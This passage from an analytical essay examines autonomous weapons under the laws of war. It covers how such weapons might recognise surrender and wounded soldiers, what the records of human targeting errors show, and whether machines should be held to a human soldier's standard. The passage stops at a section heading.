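In a clear case, a tank stands in an open field inside the approved area, with its gun and tracks in full view. Both sensors identify it as a tank with more than the required certainty and detect no people or protected objects, so the munition attacks. If the vehicle were a school bus, both sensors would have to misidentify it as a tank with that same certainty before the munition could attack.

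In a doubtful case, the vehicle under the trees scores 0.97 on the camera, but the heat sensor can establish only that it has a warm engine, and the radio link is jammed. One condition has failed, so the munition moves on. If the vehicle is a personnel carrier, it may reach the front and kill people an hour later, a risk the brigade accepted when it chose the rule.

A rule can fail in a case nobody foresaw. Suppose a farmer is using his tractor to tow away an abandoned tank. Both sensors correctly identify the tank, and tractors are not on the list of protected objects. The rule's conditions are all met, so the munition attacks and kills the farmer, although destroying the tank brings almost no military advantage. The default of restraint doesn't protect him because it applies only when a condition is in doubt, and none is.

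The brigade could add "do not attack a tank under tow", but that would cover only the case it now knows about. The limit of three strikes is more useful because it applies even if nobody anticipated the problem with tractors. It would not save the farmer, but if the reviewers can get images of the wreck, they might discover the problem before a munition hits another tractor.

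## How should the weapon treat people who may be surrendering or wounded?

The sample rule for the munition over the farmland mentions protected people near an armoured vehicle, but the vehicle's crew can also gain protection by surrendering. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) writes in *Twenty seconds to comply* that tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret to face backwards, opening the hatches, and standing on or beside the tank. Unless the brigade has listed these signs, the munition will correctly identify the tank and kill a crew that has surrendered.

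The problem is worse for weapons that attack people directly. Suppose the brigade also has a small armed drone that searches trenches for soldiers in enemy uniform. A tank that the munition identified a minute ago is still a tank, but a soldier can surrender and become protected while the drone is already diving at him. He will still be wearing the same uniform, and his rifle may be at his feet.

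### What Article 41 requires

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat, or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. A person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, if he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or if wounds, sickness or unconsciousness leave him unable to defend himself. He loses the protection if he commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

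The words "clearly expresses" mean that the person surrendering has to make the intention clear. Soldiers on land usually do this by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, though a soldier taken by surprise may raise his hands while still carrying a weapon. Retreating does not count as surrendering. Attackers generally don't have to offer the enemy a chance to surrender before they fire. A white flag is ambiguous, since some military manuals treat it as a surrender and American ones treat it only as a request to talk.

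An unconscious soldier can't signal anything, so this burden doesn't apply to him. In a commentary on the statute of the International Criminal Court, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, Michael Cottier writes that no particular signal is needed when it is obvious to the attackers that someone is out of the fight.

"Should be recognized" sets a standard that does not depend on what the attacker believes. A rifleman who fires without looking can't excuse himself by saying he never noticed the raised hands. But if the drone strikes when nobody is watching, it is unclear whose ability to recognise a surrender counts. If it is the software's, strikes by a drone not designed to detect raised hands could never break the rule, and the words "should be" would have no effect. A better test is whether a competent person looking at the drone's images would have recognised the surrender. A strike on a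 man whose raised hands are plain in the recording would fail that test, even if no one saw them at the time. The commander's knowledge at launch matters too, because he should have found out whether the software responds to raised hands.

### Sparrow's three standards

Sparrow assumes, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons can tell military targets from civilian ones. He still expects them to have difficulty recognising surrender, because they have to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are. The signals also vary between countries and types of unit, so he thinks that recognising surrender requires recognising intentions. A person who surrenders must intend to stop fighting, to submit to the enemy's control, and to signal this to the enemy so plainly that missing it would be negligent.

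How reliably the weapon must spare people who surrender depends on the standard it is held to. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers in combat spare 80 of every 100 enemies who surrender to them, and that soldiers who made every reasonable effort would spare 95.

The *empirical* standard requires the weapon only to match what soldiers actually do, so a drone that spares 85 is good enough. Sparrow thinks people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should accept this standard, since replacing soldiers with the drone would save lives. The drone fails the *reasonable expectation* standard because some of the soldiers' mistakes come from carelessness, and an army owes a surrendering enemy the same effort whether it sends a person or a machine. Under the *near-perfection* standard, even 95 is too low. Sparrow finds this standard more contestable but still arguable, because people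 who have surrendered have a right to complete protection and machine recognition has no obvious upper limit.

He does not choose between the three standards. In 2015 he thought that even the lowest might be out of reach for some years, at least in some settings. Whether a weapon could meet each standard depends heavily on the setting. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed way to surrender, so the problem hardly arises there. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag while its crew comes on deck, which a machine might recognise reliably. Infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle are the hardest case, and a weapon that met the highest standard at sea might not meet even the lowest there.

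### Short and long flights

A weapon may not need to recognise surrender if someone else has just checked that the target is not surrendering. Sparrow compares this case to a torpedo, which can run for many minutes after launch. If the enemy ship surrenders during that time, hitting it is a tragedy but not a war crime, provided that the ship was a lawful target when the crew fired. He describes autonomous weapons as being on a "tight leash" when they are used similarly, against a few targets already under observation.

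The brigade's munition loiters for hours and attacks vehicles that nobody had seen at launch, so it is on what Sparrow calls a "long leash". A commander could still defend the launch by multiplying the chance of meeting a surrendered enemy by the chance that the weapon fails to recognise him, and accepting the risk if the result is low enough. Sparrow objects that an attacker may owe precautions to the particular person in front of the weapon, and that an average worked out before launch doesn't satisfy that duty. He also points out that the law forbids ordering that there be no survivors, and that a commander who knowingly sends a weapon that can't recognise surrender may leave some enemies no chance to give up.

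The second objection depends on whether the ban requires attackers to preserve the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them from deliberately denying it. Sparrow says he remains conflicted about weapons on a long leash. He can imagine a risk low enough to accept, but it still seems wrong to him to launch a weapon that might strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

### Wood's reply

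Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law does not require attackers to guess a person's unexpressed intentions. Someone who wants protection must clearly express an intention to surrender, and Wood says software can detect the usual gestures. He cites reports that some South Korean sentry guns can call on people to surrender and recognise several signs that they are doing so. These claims of capability don't establish how often the guns make mistakes.

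Wood's reading of "clearly expresses" is the better one. If a man drops his rifle and raises both hands, the weapon does not need to determine why. But this solves only part of the problem, because the training images may not include a gesture that is clear to a person, and a wounded man may make no gesture at all.

Wood points out that an injury protects a soldier only if it leaves him unable to defend himself, and that someone who keeps fighting while badly hurt remains a lawful target. He also rejects the view, in the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, that a defenceless enemy is hors de combat even if he has not laid down his arms. If the commentary is right, a lone soldier caught in the open under an armed drone might already be protected. Wood replies that even an unarmed man can kill, and that superior firepower can't force anyone to stop fighting.

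He bases his main argument on his reading of the Rendulic rule, under which aircrews need not recognise wounded men they cannot see. He concludes that an autonomous weapon's distance and sensors likewise affect what its users can be expected to recognise.

The comparison with pilots is weaker than it looks. A pilot misses the wounded because of his height and speed, while a designer chooses what an autonomous weapon can sense, so the earlier objection about cheap sensors applies here too. A pilot who sees raised hands must also hold fire, but an autonomous drone may record a sharp image of the same hands and attack anyway because its software has no category for them. The ICRC says that distance does not lessen legal obligations and that drone operators have the same responsibilities as the pilots of crewed aircraft. An operator who saw the hands on his screen would have to stop, and it would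 be odd if the army owed the person raising them less because it had removed the operator.

Wood thinks a critical mission may justify using a very limited system, though he does not treat a weapon's limits as an excuse. He bases this on the rule of proportionality, which weighs military advantage against harm to civilians, but Article 41 contains no such balance. An important mission may affect how closely an attacker can be expected to look, but it can't make it lawful to attack someone who should be recognised as having surrendered.

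### False surrender

Pretending to surrender in order to attack is *perfidy*, the crime of exploiting an enemy's respect for the law. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether an attack was perfidy. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept the surrender and were killed by gunfire. The shots may have come from other Argentines who didn't know about the flag.

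Sparrow argues that a weapon must distinguish real surrenders from false ones, which is harder than recognising the gesture. Otherwise enemy soldiers could raise their hands whenever a drone appeared and resume fighting once it left. If they fired straight after the drone broke off, it could probably detect that. But to disregard their next surrender, it would have to be sure that they were the same people and were pretending again.

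A weapon with no crew can take more risk than a soldier when someone appears to surrender. Oleg Fedorishin, head of research at the Ukrainian robot maker DevDroid, makes this point in Antena 3's *Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*. If a man who has supposedly surrendered sets off a grenade beside a robot, the worst result is a destroyed robot. So the weapon can treat every recognised gesture of surrender as genuine until the person commits a hostile act. This rule will sometimes let an enemy escape, and he may kill someone later. But wrongly rejecting a surrender kills a person who has given up and teaches his comrades that surrendering is useless, which prolongs the fighting for both sides.

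This policy doesn't settle what happens next, since a drone can't take anyone prisoner. Cottier, as quoted by the Case Matrix Network, explains that the ban on attacking people hors de combat covers the interval before they become prisoners of war. With no troops nearby, that interval could last for hours. Sparrow thinks soldiers nobody collects may rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time, and he worries that this would make every surrender to a machine look false. Recording the surrender and reporting its location would help, because people could then collect the prisoners and keep other weapons away.

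### Surrenders to machines in Ukraine

Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones and ground robots several times. Ukraine published instructions for surrendering to its drones in 2022, and the Lieber Institute's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* reports that a defence ministry video confirmed at least one such surrender. *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes an operation in the summer of 2025 in which two soldiers surrendered to ground robots and drones controlled by a pilot miles away, with no infantry present. The unit's commander called the operation the first of its kind, but the reporters found this hard to corroborate.

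In January 2026, DevDroid released a video of three soldiers, one of them covered in blood, surrendering to a robot armed with a machine gun. According to enikos.gr's *Ρώσοι στρατιώτες παραδίδονται σε ουκρανικό ρομπότ στο πεδίο της μάχης*, the robot has some AI for detecting targets, but it was under remote control and an aerial drone was watching. Fedorishin thinks Ukrainian troops were probably nearby too.

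The largest claim dates from the autumn. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that Ukraine took more than 250 prisoners during an offensive in which it dropped armed robots behind Russian lines. People in distant command centres controlled the robots, and video shows human captors guarding the prisoners. CNN could not verify the claims.

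These cases are good evidence that soldiers will surrender to a machine and that a remote operator can recognise a surrender through a camera. A person was operating the machine in every robot surrender for which the reports describe the controls, so the cases are not evidence that software can recognise one. Ukraine also chose which videos to publish, and an army has little reason to publish a surrender that its drone ignored.

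Ukraine claimed in 2023 to be using autonomous drones without human oversight, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Continuing Autonomous Arms Race*. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* claims that Ukraine has since changed its drone training to treat fairly ambiguous targets as threats, and that this makes automated drones more likely to hit wounded soldiers. This claim is about the risk of such strikes, not how many have occurred.

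### Possible rules

The simplest rule is that an autonomous weapon may attack only vehicles and equipment, not people. The brigade would have to give up its trench drone, but its munition would no longer need to interpret what individual soldiers are doing. Crews would still be in danger, and Sparrow points out that even a strike meant only to disable a tank's gun can kill the people inside. The brigade could reduce that danger by forbidding attacks on any vehicle with a reversed turret, open hatches or people standing on it. Some enemy crews would leave their hatches open on purpose, and the munition would not attack those tanks.

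A second rule would allow attacks on people wherever tests show that the weapon can detect surrender. The test result alone is not enough, because many soldiers tend to surrender at once when their side is losing. Suppose the drone recognises 90 per cent of surrenders and mistakes 5 per cent of fighting soldiers for surrendering ones. If 2 of the 100 soldiers it finds are surrendering, about 0.2 per cent of those it attacks will be surrendering. With the same software, the figure rises to about 9.5 per cent if 50 of them are surrendering.

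Detecting raised hands also doesn't protect people who are unconscious. Wood accepts that a weapon that can't recognise incapacitation must be limited to attacking enemies who are clearly not incapacitated. Sparrow discusses one such limit, attacking only people who are firing. Enemy soldiers would soon learn to stop firing when a drone came near, which would be useful in itself, but the drone could not attack troops who were moving or waiting.

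Sparrow also considers a radio beacon that soldiers would switch on to surrender. It would work only if armies supplied one to every soldier, and anyone who lost theirs would have no way to surrender.

The third rule is to pause, give a warning and look again before attacking. A second look is more useful with a soldier than with a bus, because a soldier who hears the warning can drop his rifle. The rule goes beyond what the law usually requires, and it gives up surprise. It suits a sentry gun or a ground robot better than a munition that has only seconds to strike. A wounded man may not be able to respond, so the weapon must not treat silence or stillness as a refusal to surrender.

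Repeated strikes cause some of the danger to the wounded. Wood suggests single strikes as one way to use a weapon that can't recognise the wounded, since a munition that has exploded can't attack the people it injured. But if the brigade launches fifty munitions, the second can attack the survivors of the first. The brigade could forbid any strike within 200 metres of an earlier one until a person has looked at images of the place. The munitions would need to share their strike positions, and when jamming prevents this, the only safe option is to give each munition its own area.

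## How often do human soldiers misidentify their targets?

Applying Sparrow's empirical standard to an autonomous weapon requires data on how well soldiers perform. Most of the available figures count civilian deaths or air strikes. They omit the number of civilians whom soldiers observed and correctly left alone, which researchers need to calculate a false-alarm rate like the one testers report for software.

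### Civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq

CNA found that mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, making it as common a cause as civilians being close to a real target. In Kunar province in May 2011, for example, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. One seemed to have a weapon slung across the back, and none wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men preparing an attack. They were girls cutting grass with metal sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. The soldiers' attack killed one girl and wounded four others.

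"About half" is the share of the harm due to misidentification. That share would rise if a force got better at sparing bystanders near real targets, even if its soldiers identified people just as accurately as before.

Soldiers also misidentify their own side. In the major combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 per cent. At Nasiriyah, ground troops did not know where another Marine company was, and they told the pilots of A-10 attack aircraft that there were no friendly forces beyond a bridge. The pilots attacked the company at least eight times and killed at least ten Marines.

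Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, came closer to an error rate because they started from strikes instead of deaths. They chose three built-up areas of northern Iraq that the Islamic State (ISIS) had lost, and visited the sites of all 103 air strikes they could identify from the period of ISIS rule. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and traces of fighters, and compared satellite images. US Air Force analysts then checked the coordinates against the American-led coalition's strike log.

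Khan and Gopal found 30 sites within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike, and six of those strikes had killed civilians. When they widened the distance to 600 metres, 15 of 65 strikes had done so. At both distances, about one strike in five killed civilians, while the coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in about one strike in 157 across its whole campaign in Iraq.

The sample is so small that, even if it were random, six deadly strikes out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 37 per cent. Some of the gap is probably also due to the survey covering towns while the coalition's figure covers the whole country. But the coalition's records were clearly unreliable. Its log listed no strike closer than 600 metres to a water plant in the town of Qaiyara, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant.

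PBS's *Report finds disparities in civilian deaths from U.S.-led ISIS bombing campaign* says that 20 of the 103 strikes caused civilian casualties. This one-in-five figure isn't a misidentification rate either, because in about a third of the deadly strikes the civilians seem to have died because they were near an ISIS target. In about half of the deadly strikes, Khan and Gopal found no discernible ISIS target nearby, so roughly one strike in ten caused civilian casualties with no apparent target nearby. That is only a rough guide to misidentification, because fighters may have left without a trace, and a mistaken strike on an empty house wouldn't count. It also can't be turned into a false-alarm rate without knowing how many civilian buildings the targeting staff considered. Ten mistaken strikes would mean a rate of 5 per cent if they had considered 200, but 0.5 per cent if they had considered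 2,000.

Many of these mistakes had little to do with eyesight. In ASU Now's *ASU professors say military is off when reporting civilian deaths* (2017), Khan describes a strike that hit about half an hour after an ISIS fighter left the area. A soldier or sensor could recognise the right building and still make that mistake.

### How an assumption survives surveillance

Khan and Gopal obtained part of the coalition's report on a 2015 strike in Mosul that destroyed the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother and killed four members of the family. Intelligence reports had identified the houses as an ISIS command centre, apparently because a source confused them with a neighbouring compound that ISIS had once occupied. A drone then filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed men opening a gate for visitors, which the analysts interpreted as controlling access to a headquarters.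 They saw no weapons, but reasoned that ISIS hides its weapons at such places. They also saw no women or children outdoors, but most of the filming took place in fierce afternoon heat, and women in Mosul stayed inside to avoid the religious police.

In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, Adil Haque argues that verifying a target means looking for evidence that does *not* fit a civilian house. Men open gates at both homes and headquarters. If they are equally likely to do so at either, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it does not change the probability that a building is a headquarters. Yet the report says the footage gave the analysts "a level of confidence" in the target.

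The same pattern recurs in the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian casualties. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) draws on more than 1,300 of them. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, highlights two errors from Khan's work. Strike planners mistook everyday objects and activities for threats, and they knew too little about local life, such as how Ramadan or midday heat changes people's movements. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, Khan discusses a "heavy object" that someone seemed to be dragging into a building and that turned out to be a child. Watching for longer doesn't always help. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, describes a 2016 strike in Raqqa that killed at least seven civilians. The coalition had watched their building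 for six hours and wrongly concluded that they were carrying weapons.

Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, use these records to separate misidentification from other failures, such as not detecting civilians near a real target or dropping a bomb just before a civilian enters the area. They argue that the errors often come from faults in the system that the military could correct. However, the records can't provide an error rate, because they cover only reported cases and units sometimes investigated themselves. After a 2016 attack on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, American forces reported killing 85 fighters, but they had hit houses, according to Khan's article on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

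Error rates also vary with how a force organises its work. One study that CNA cites found that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their good cameras and small warheads. CNA blames a complicated chain of command and poor information sharing, and says the result applies only to that time and place. In Uruzgan in 2010, imagery analysts watching a convoy on video reported children, but they could reach the ground commander only through the drone's crew, and the warning never got to him. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles and realised they might be women. A single rate of human error would not describe everyone involved in this attack, or even the same pilots throughout it.

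### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. Rob Trsek (2014), in *Cutting the Cord*, a paper he wrote at the US Air Force's war college, summarises the official findings. Several checks should have protected the helicopters:

| Check | What happened |
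|---|---|
| A radar aircraft tells the fighters which contacts are friendly | Its crew knew the helicopters were in the area but did not tell the fighters, and never labelled the contacts friendly or hostile |
| The helicopters' transponders answer an electronic challenge | One mode had the wrong code for the area; another gave a correct reply once, then failed repeatedly for unknown reasons |
| A pilot flies past and looks | The lead pilot took the helicopters for Hinds, a Soviet-made type that Iraq used |
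| The pilots contact an airborne commander | They did not make the call |

The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that look much like a Hind's weapons pods, so the visual mistake is understandable. In Trsek's reconstruction, the rules of engagement required at least that no friendly aircraft were present, that enemy aircraft were present, that they were flying in the no-fly zone, and that the pilots had a clear field of fire. Once the lead pilot had identified the helicopters as Hinds, he considered the first three conditions met, so one mistake settled three conditions that the rules listed separately.

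Trsek thinks an autonomous weapon might have done better, because it would have had better optics, would not have wanted a kill, and would not have skipped the call. He accepts that it could also have mistaken fuel tanks for weapons pods. His point about the call is the strongest, because software reliably carries out the steps programmed into it. There was also a correct transponder reply, so a rule that any friendly reply blocks an attack would have saved the helicopters, whether a pilot or an autonomous weapon was following it.

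### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike destroyed a car in Kabul, killing the driver, an aid worker for an American charity, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military believed that the driver was helping ISIS's Afghan branch and carrying explosives. It expected another attack after a bombing at the airport three days earlier, which killed at least 182 people, including 13 American troops, as Common Dreams reports.

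The law professor Kevin Jon Heller summarizes the findings of the Air Force general who investigated the strike in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Intelligence had led the military to expect a car of a particular make and model at a particular location. The drone operators saw a matching car there and inferred that it was the bomb. A nutrition charity worked there, and the operators saw people moving around the compound in unexpected ways, but neither fact changed their minds. The general blamed *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest.

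American rules of engagement normally require positive identification, and the operators appear to have felt certain enough to meet that requirement. A rule that depends on people's certainty doesn't work when they are more certain than their evidence warrants. A confidence threshold failed for the same reason with the Air Force's overconfident program.

An autonomous weapon might not have spared the family. If its target profile had specified a car of that model at that location, it could have attacked the same car without any confirmation bias, because the people who wrote the profile would already have made the mistake. People can also neglect the base rate, as software can. In a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation that Heller gives, a commander attacks a white Jeep with a black roof because it matches an intelligence report, although most cars in the area match it too.

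### When a machine is part of the mistake

On 2 April 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in central Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad and killed its pilot. CNA's account makes it possible to distinguish the machine's error from the errors of the people around it.

The Patriot system's error was misclassifying the jet as a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. The operator then ordered the launchers into operating mode without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later. The operator had also not been following the available information, including a radar aircraft's report that the jet was friendly. Before the jet appeared, planners had failed to set return corridors for friendly aircraft, and Patriot crews had not been trained to compare outside reports with their own radar.

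Either a correct classification or a proper check would have saved the pilot. People tallying machine errors and human errors could count his death as both, or each side of the debate could count it only as the kind of error that supports its case.

Blame was divided differently when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily, while some of the crew reported that it was descending. Trsek agrees that the system had the altitude right, but describes the identification as more ambiguous than Kahn and colleagues do. The ship received a civilian transponder code and, once, a military one, and the crew never settled the aircraft's identity. The captain had less than four minutes to decide while his ship was fighting gunboats. Under rules of engagement revised after an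 earlier attack on another American ship, commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

### What psychology adds

Heller uses psychological research to argue that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. Human Rights Watch, for instance, expected a soldier to recognise a frightened civilian, but Heller cites research in which people often mistook fear for sadness and sadness for anger.

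Several of the experiments tested how people decide whether someone is armed. Police officers who saw brief images of men holding guns or household objects mistakenly shot black men more often than white men. They could tell guns from other objects equally well whether the man was black or white, but they required less certainty before shooting a black man. American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another study, students holding a gun were more likely to identify other people's objects as guns.

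Stress and fatigue make mistaken shootings more likely. In one study, soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a mentally demanding task became 16 per cent more likely to shoot at the wrong target. In another, anxious police officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions as calm ones, and shot nearly one in five of the suspects who were surrendering. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants.

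These percentages don't transfer directly to a battlefield. A student who shoots at a photograph kills nobody and is in no danger. The student also has only a fraction of a second to decide, while a drone crew may have hours. Experimenters choose scenes that are likely to cause mistakes, which inflates the error rate. But a laboratory leaves out most of the noise, heat and fear of combat, which would tend to increase errors.

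Evidence from military personnel doing their own jobs is more persuasive. Patriot operators judged the same information about an aircraft differently depending on the order in which they received it, and relied too much on whatever came first. In six realistic 18-minute scenarios with radar signals, flight schedules and radio calls, trained naval air-defence officers ignored base rates and gave too little thought to whether their sources were reliable. They also remembered the evidence that supported their conclusions best. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

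These effects therefore probably run in the same direction in combat, even if their size differs. Investigations such as the one into the Kabul strike support this, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because investigators look for bias after a disaster and seldom examine cases in which a crew's first impression was right.

Heller doubts that training can remove these biases. Warning people about them has little effect, and methods such as deliberately considering the opposite conclusion take time that soldiers under fire don't have. But human performance can still improve. The changes that CNA credits with reducing civilian casualties in Afghanistan mostly altered planning, so that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure.

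Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law better than soldiers do. His evidence supports the claim that soldiers make many mistakes, but not the claim that machines make fewer. The recognition tests in unfamiliar surroundings give reason to doubt that they do.

### What a fair comparison would need

A test comparing soldiers with software would have to show both the same scenes. These should include unusual ones, such as girls with sickles or a helicopter with fuel tanks, and the proportion of civilians should match the place where the force will fight. The test should also last long enough for people to get tired, because steady performance is one of a machine's advantages.

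A fair test would give the soldiers and the software the same information. It would be unfair to compare a pilot who gets one glimpse at high speed with software that processes a sharp image for a minute. If the soldiers know from a briefing that a charity works in the compound, the software should have that fact in a form it can use. If the software can't use such information, the test has revealed a weakness in the software.

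A test comparing soldiers with machines would also need to give both the same consequences for error. A soldier who expects to die if he fails to shoot an attacker will fire on weaker evidence than a machine, which has no life at risk. If both were given the same rule for how many missed targets are acceptable to avoid one mistaken attack, the test would isolate their ability to recognise targets. A second test could then use the consequences each would face in combat, because a force may legitimately let a machine wait where it would not ask a soldier to.

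Finally, the test has to count both missed military targets and mistaken attacks on civilian ones. Suppose soldiers and a machine each examine 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles. The soldiers attack 80 of the military vehicles and 5 of the civilian ones, while the machine attacks 95 military and 10 civilian. The machine makes 15 more hits and 5 more mistakes, so it does better only if a mistaken attack is less than three times as bad as a hit is good. With 2,000 civilian vehicles and the same error rates, it would make 100 more mistakes for the same 15 extra hits, and would do better only if a mistaken attack were less than about a seventh as bad as a hit is good. A clearer test would raise the machine's threshold for attacking until it also attacked only 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles, then check whether it still hit more than 80 of the military ones.

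Some existing studies include parts of this design. Everyone in the naval air-defence simulation faced the same scenarios, which could also be used to test software. CNA's drone figures compare two ways of fighting in one war, but people chose the targets in both. Kahn and colleagues' aircraft test measured how well cadets identified aircraft, but it didn't measure a real AI system because its AI advice was random. CNA recommends that states compare the rates of mistaken attacks by autonomous and other weapons. It adds that if the autonomous weapon's rate is lower, using it might count as one of the feasible precautions that Article 57 requires.

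A force could run the software silently on the same live video that its operators watch, and record what each would attack. It would then have to use the same method to check what both sets of targets were. If it judged its soldiers by its own strike log and the software by a survey like Khan and Gopal's, the software could look about thirty times worse even if both made the same mistakes. Even a careful survey would cover only the places the force had struck. To count missed targets and civilians correctly spared, the force would need exercises with vehicles and people whose identity it already knew.

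## Should an autonomous weapon be held to the standard of a human soldier?

Suppose a fair test showed that the munition attacks civilian vehicles no more often than soldiers do. Many people would consider that good enough, because of an argument like this:

1. A soldier who reasonably believes that a target is lawful may attack it, even if the belief turns out to be false.
2. An autonomous weapon does the soldier's task.
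3. The same standard applies to everyone and everything that does the same task.

It follows that a weapon that errs no more often than a reasonable soldier is acceptable.

The first premise is close to the Rendulic rule, and both excuse individual mistakes but not a known rate of them. Even if careful soldiers mistakenly attack 5 of every 100 civilian vehicles they examine, no one is entitled to attack 5 in every 100, because each mistake is excusable only if the soldier tried to avoid it.

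The second premise is true of only part of a soldier's job. A soldier also asks questions, reports what he sees, takes prisoners and can refuse an order. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood warns that phrases such as "robot soldiers" lead people to confuse the rules for combatants with the rules for weapons, and he treats current systems purely as weapons. But the munition takes over the choice of what to attack, so the analogy might still hold for that choice. That depends on the third premise, because soldiers and machines differ in ways that could justify different standards.

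### A weapon has no life to defend

Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, argues that a robot can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain, because it doesn't need to protect itself. Wood adds that a robot can move closer to see or hear better, which would make a soldier an easy target. He concludes that a force should expect a robot to take more risks than a soldier to confirm a target's identity.

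Under the threshold formula, counting a soldier's own safety lets him fire at less certain targets than an uncrewed weapon may. Suppose the harm of hitting a civilian counts 9, the military gain from hitting an enemy counts 1, and the soldier's safety also counts 1. Hitting an enemy is then worth 2, so the soldier's threshold is 9/11, or 0.82. For an uncrewed weapon, only the military gain counts, so the threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. If 100 possible targets are each 85 per cent likely to be enemies, the soldier may fire at all of them and will hit about 15 civilians, while the weapon must hold fire and will let about 85 enemies go.

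A weapon that only matched a soldier's error rate could be too ready to fire, because some of the soldier's mistakes are excused by the danger he was in, and that excuse doesn't apply to a machine. Wood accepts that losing an expensive robot matters morally to some extent, since the money for a new one could have helped people elsewhere, but he thinks it arguably matters less than losing a human life. If the robot's survival is given a weight of 0.1, its threshold for firing falls only from 0.90 to 0.89.

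The best reply is that the weapon may be protecting other people. If a gun guards a base and the safety of the people inside is given a value of 1, the gun's threshold is again 0.82. That is a good reason for a lower threshold in defence, but it doesn't apply to every uncrewed weapon. For the munition over the farmland, the value of destroying an armoured vehicle already includes the safety of the people the vehicle would otherwise attack, so a commander who added their safety would count it twice.

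Arkin also describes only what designers *can* do. A military that worried about the cost of losing its robots could program them to shoot early. Though the robots have no lives to protect, they would then make the same mistakes as a frightened soldier.

Wood uses the same advantages to argue against lethal autonomous weapons. He grants, only for the sake of argument, that a robot could aim better than any person, take risks freely and wait for more information. Such a robot, he argues, would have little need to kill, and the law forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. His conclusion may hold for a ground robot that could disarm someone, but the munition can attack only by exploding, and an enemy crew left alive may go on to kill other people.

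### Whose belief has to be reasonable?

In the analogy, a soldier's reasonable belief excuses him, but the munition may have no beliefs. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, say that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. If so, a machine can't attack for the right reasons or the wrong ones. Its lack of bad motives is an advantage if soldiers often have them. Wood cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which 4 per cent of soldiers and 7 per cent of marines admitted harming non-combatants unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically.

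A defender of the analogy can reply that only the commander's belief has to be reasonable. Before launch, the commander believes that the munition will identify targets with a certain reliability in a certain place, and the test results either support that belief or don't. The munition itself needs only a reliable process. Devitt considers reliabilism, the theory that beliefs are justified if reliable processes produce them, as one framework for evaluating autonomous weapons. Testers can measure a classifier's reliability without deciding whether it has beliefs.

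This reply works, but it replaces the soldier in the analogy with the commander. A soldier's belief is about the vehicle in front of him, while the commander's is about how a weapon will perform over hours of flight. The commander also has more time and evidence, so a mistake that would be reasonable for a soldier under fire may not be reasonable for the commander.

### Mistakes that every copy shares

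Scharre warns that every weapon of a type can share the same flaw. This also counts against the analogy, because an average error rate does not show whether errors will happen together. Suppose fifty soldiers and fifty identical munitions each encounter one unusual tractor a day, and each has a 10 per cent chance of mistaking it for a target. If the soldiers' mistakes are independent, they will attack about 5 tractors on a typical day and almost never 20 or more. If the munitions all fail under the same conditions, they will attack all 50 tractors on about one day in ten and none on the other days.

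Soldiers' mistakes aren't fully independent either, because soldiers share briefings, intelligence and training. Engineers can correct a shared fault in every copy at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. But engineers can make the correction only after somebody has noticed the mistakes, and by then all fifty munitions may have struck. A standard for the weapon therefore needs a limit like the sample rule's three strikes before a review, in addition to the average error rate that the soldier analogy supplies.

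### Testing before use

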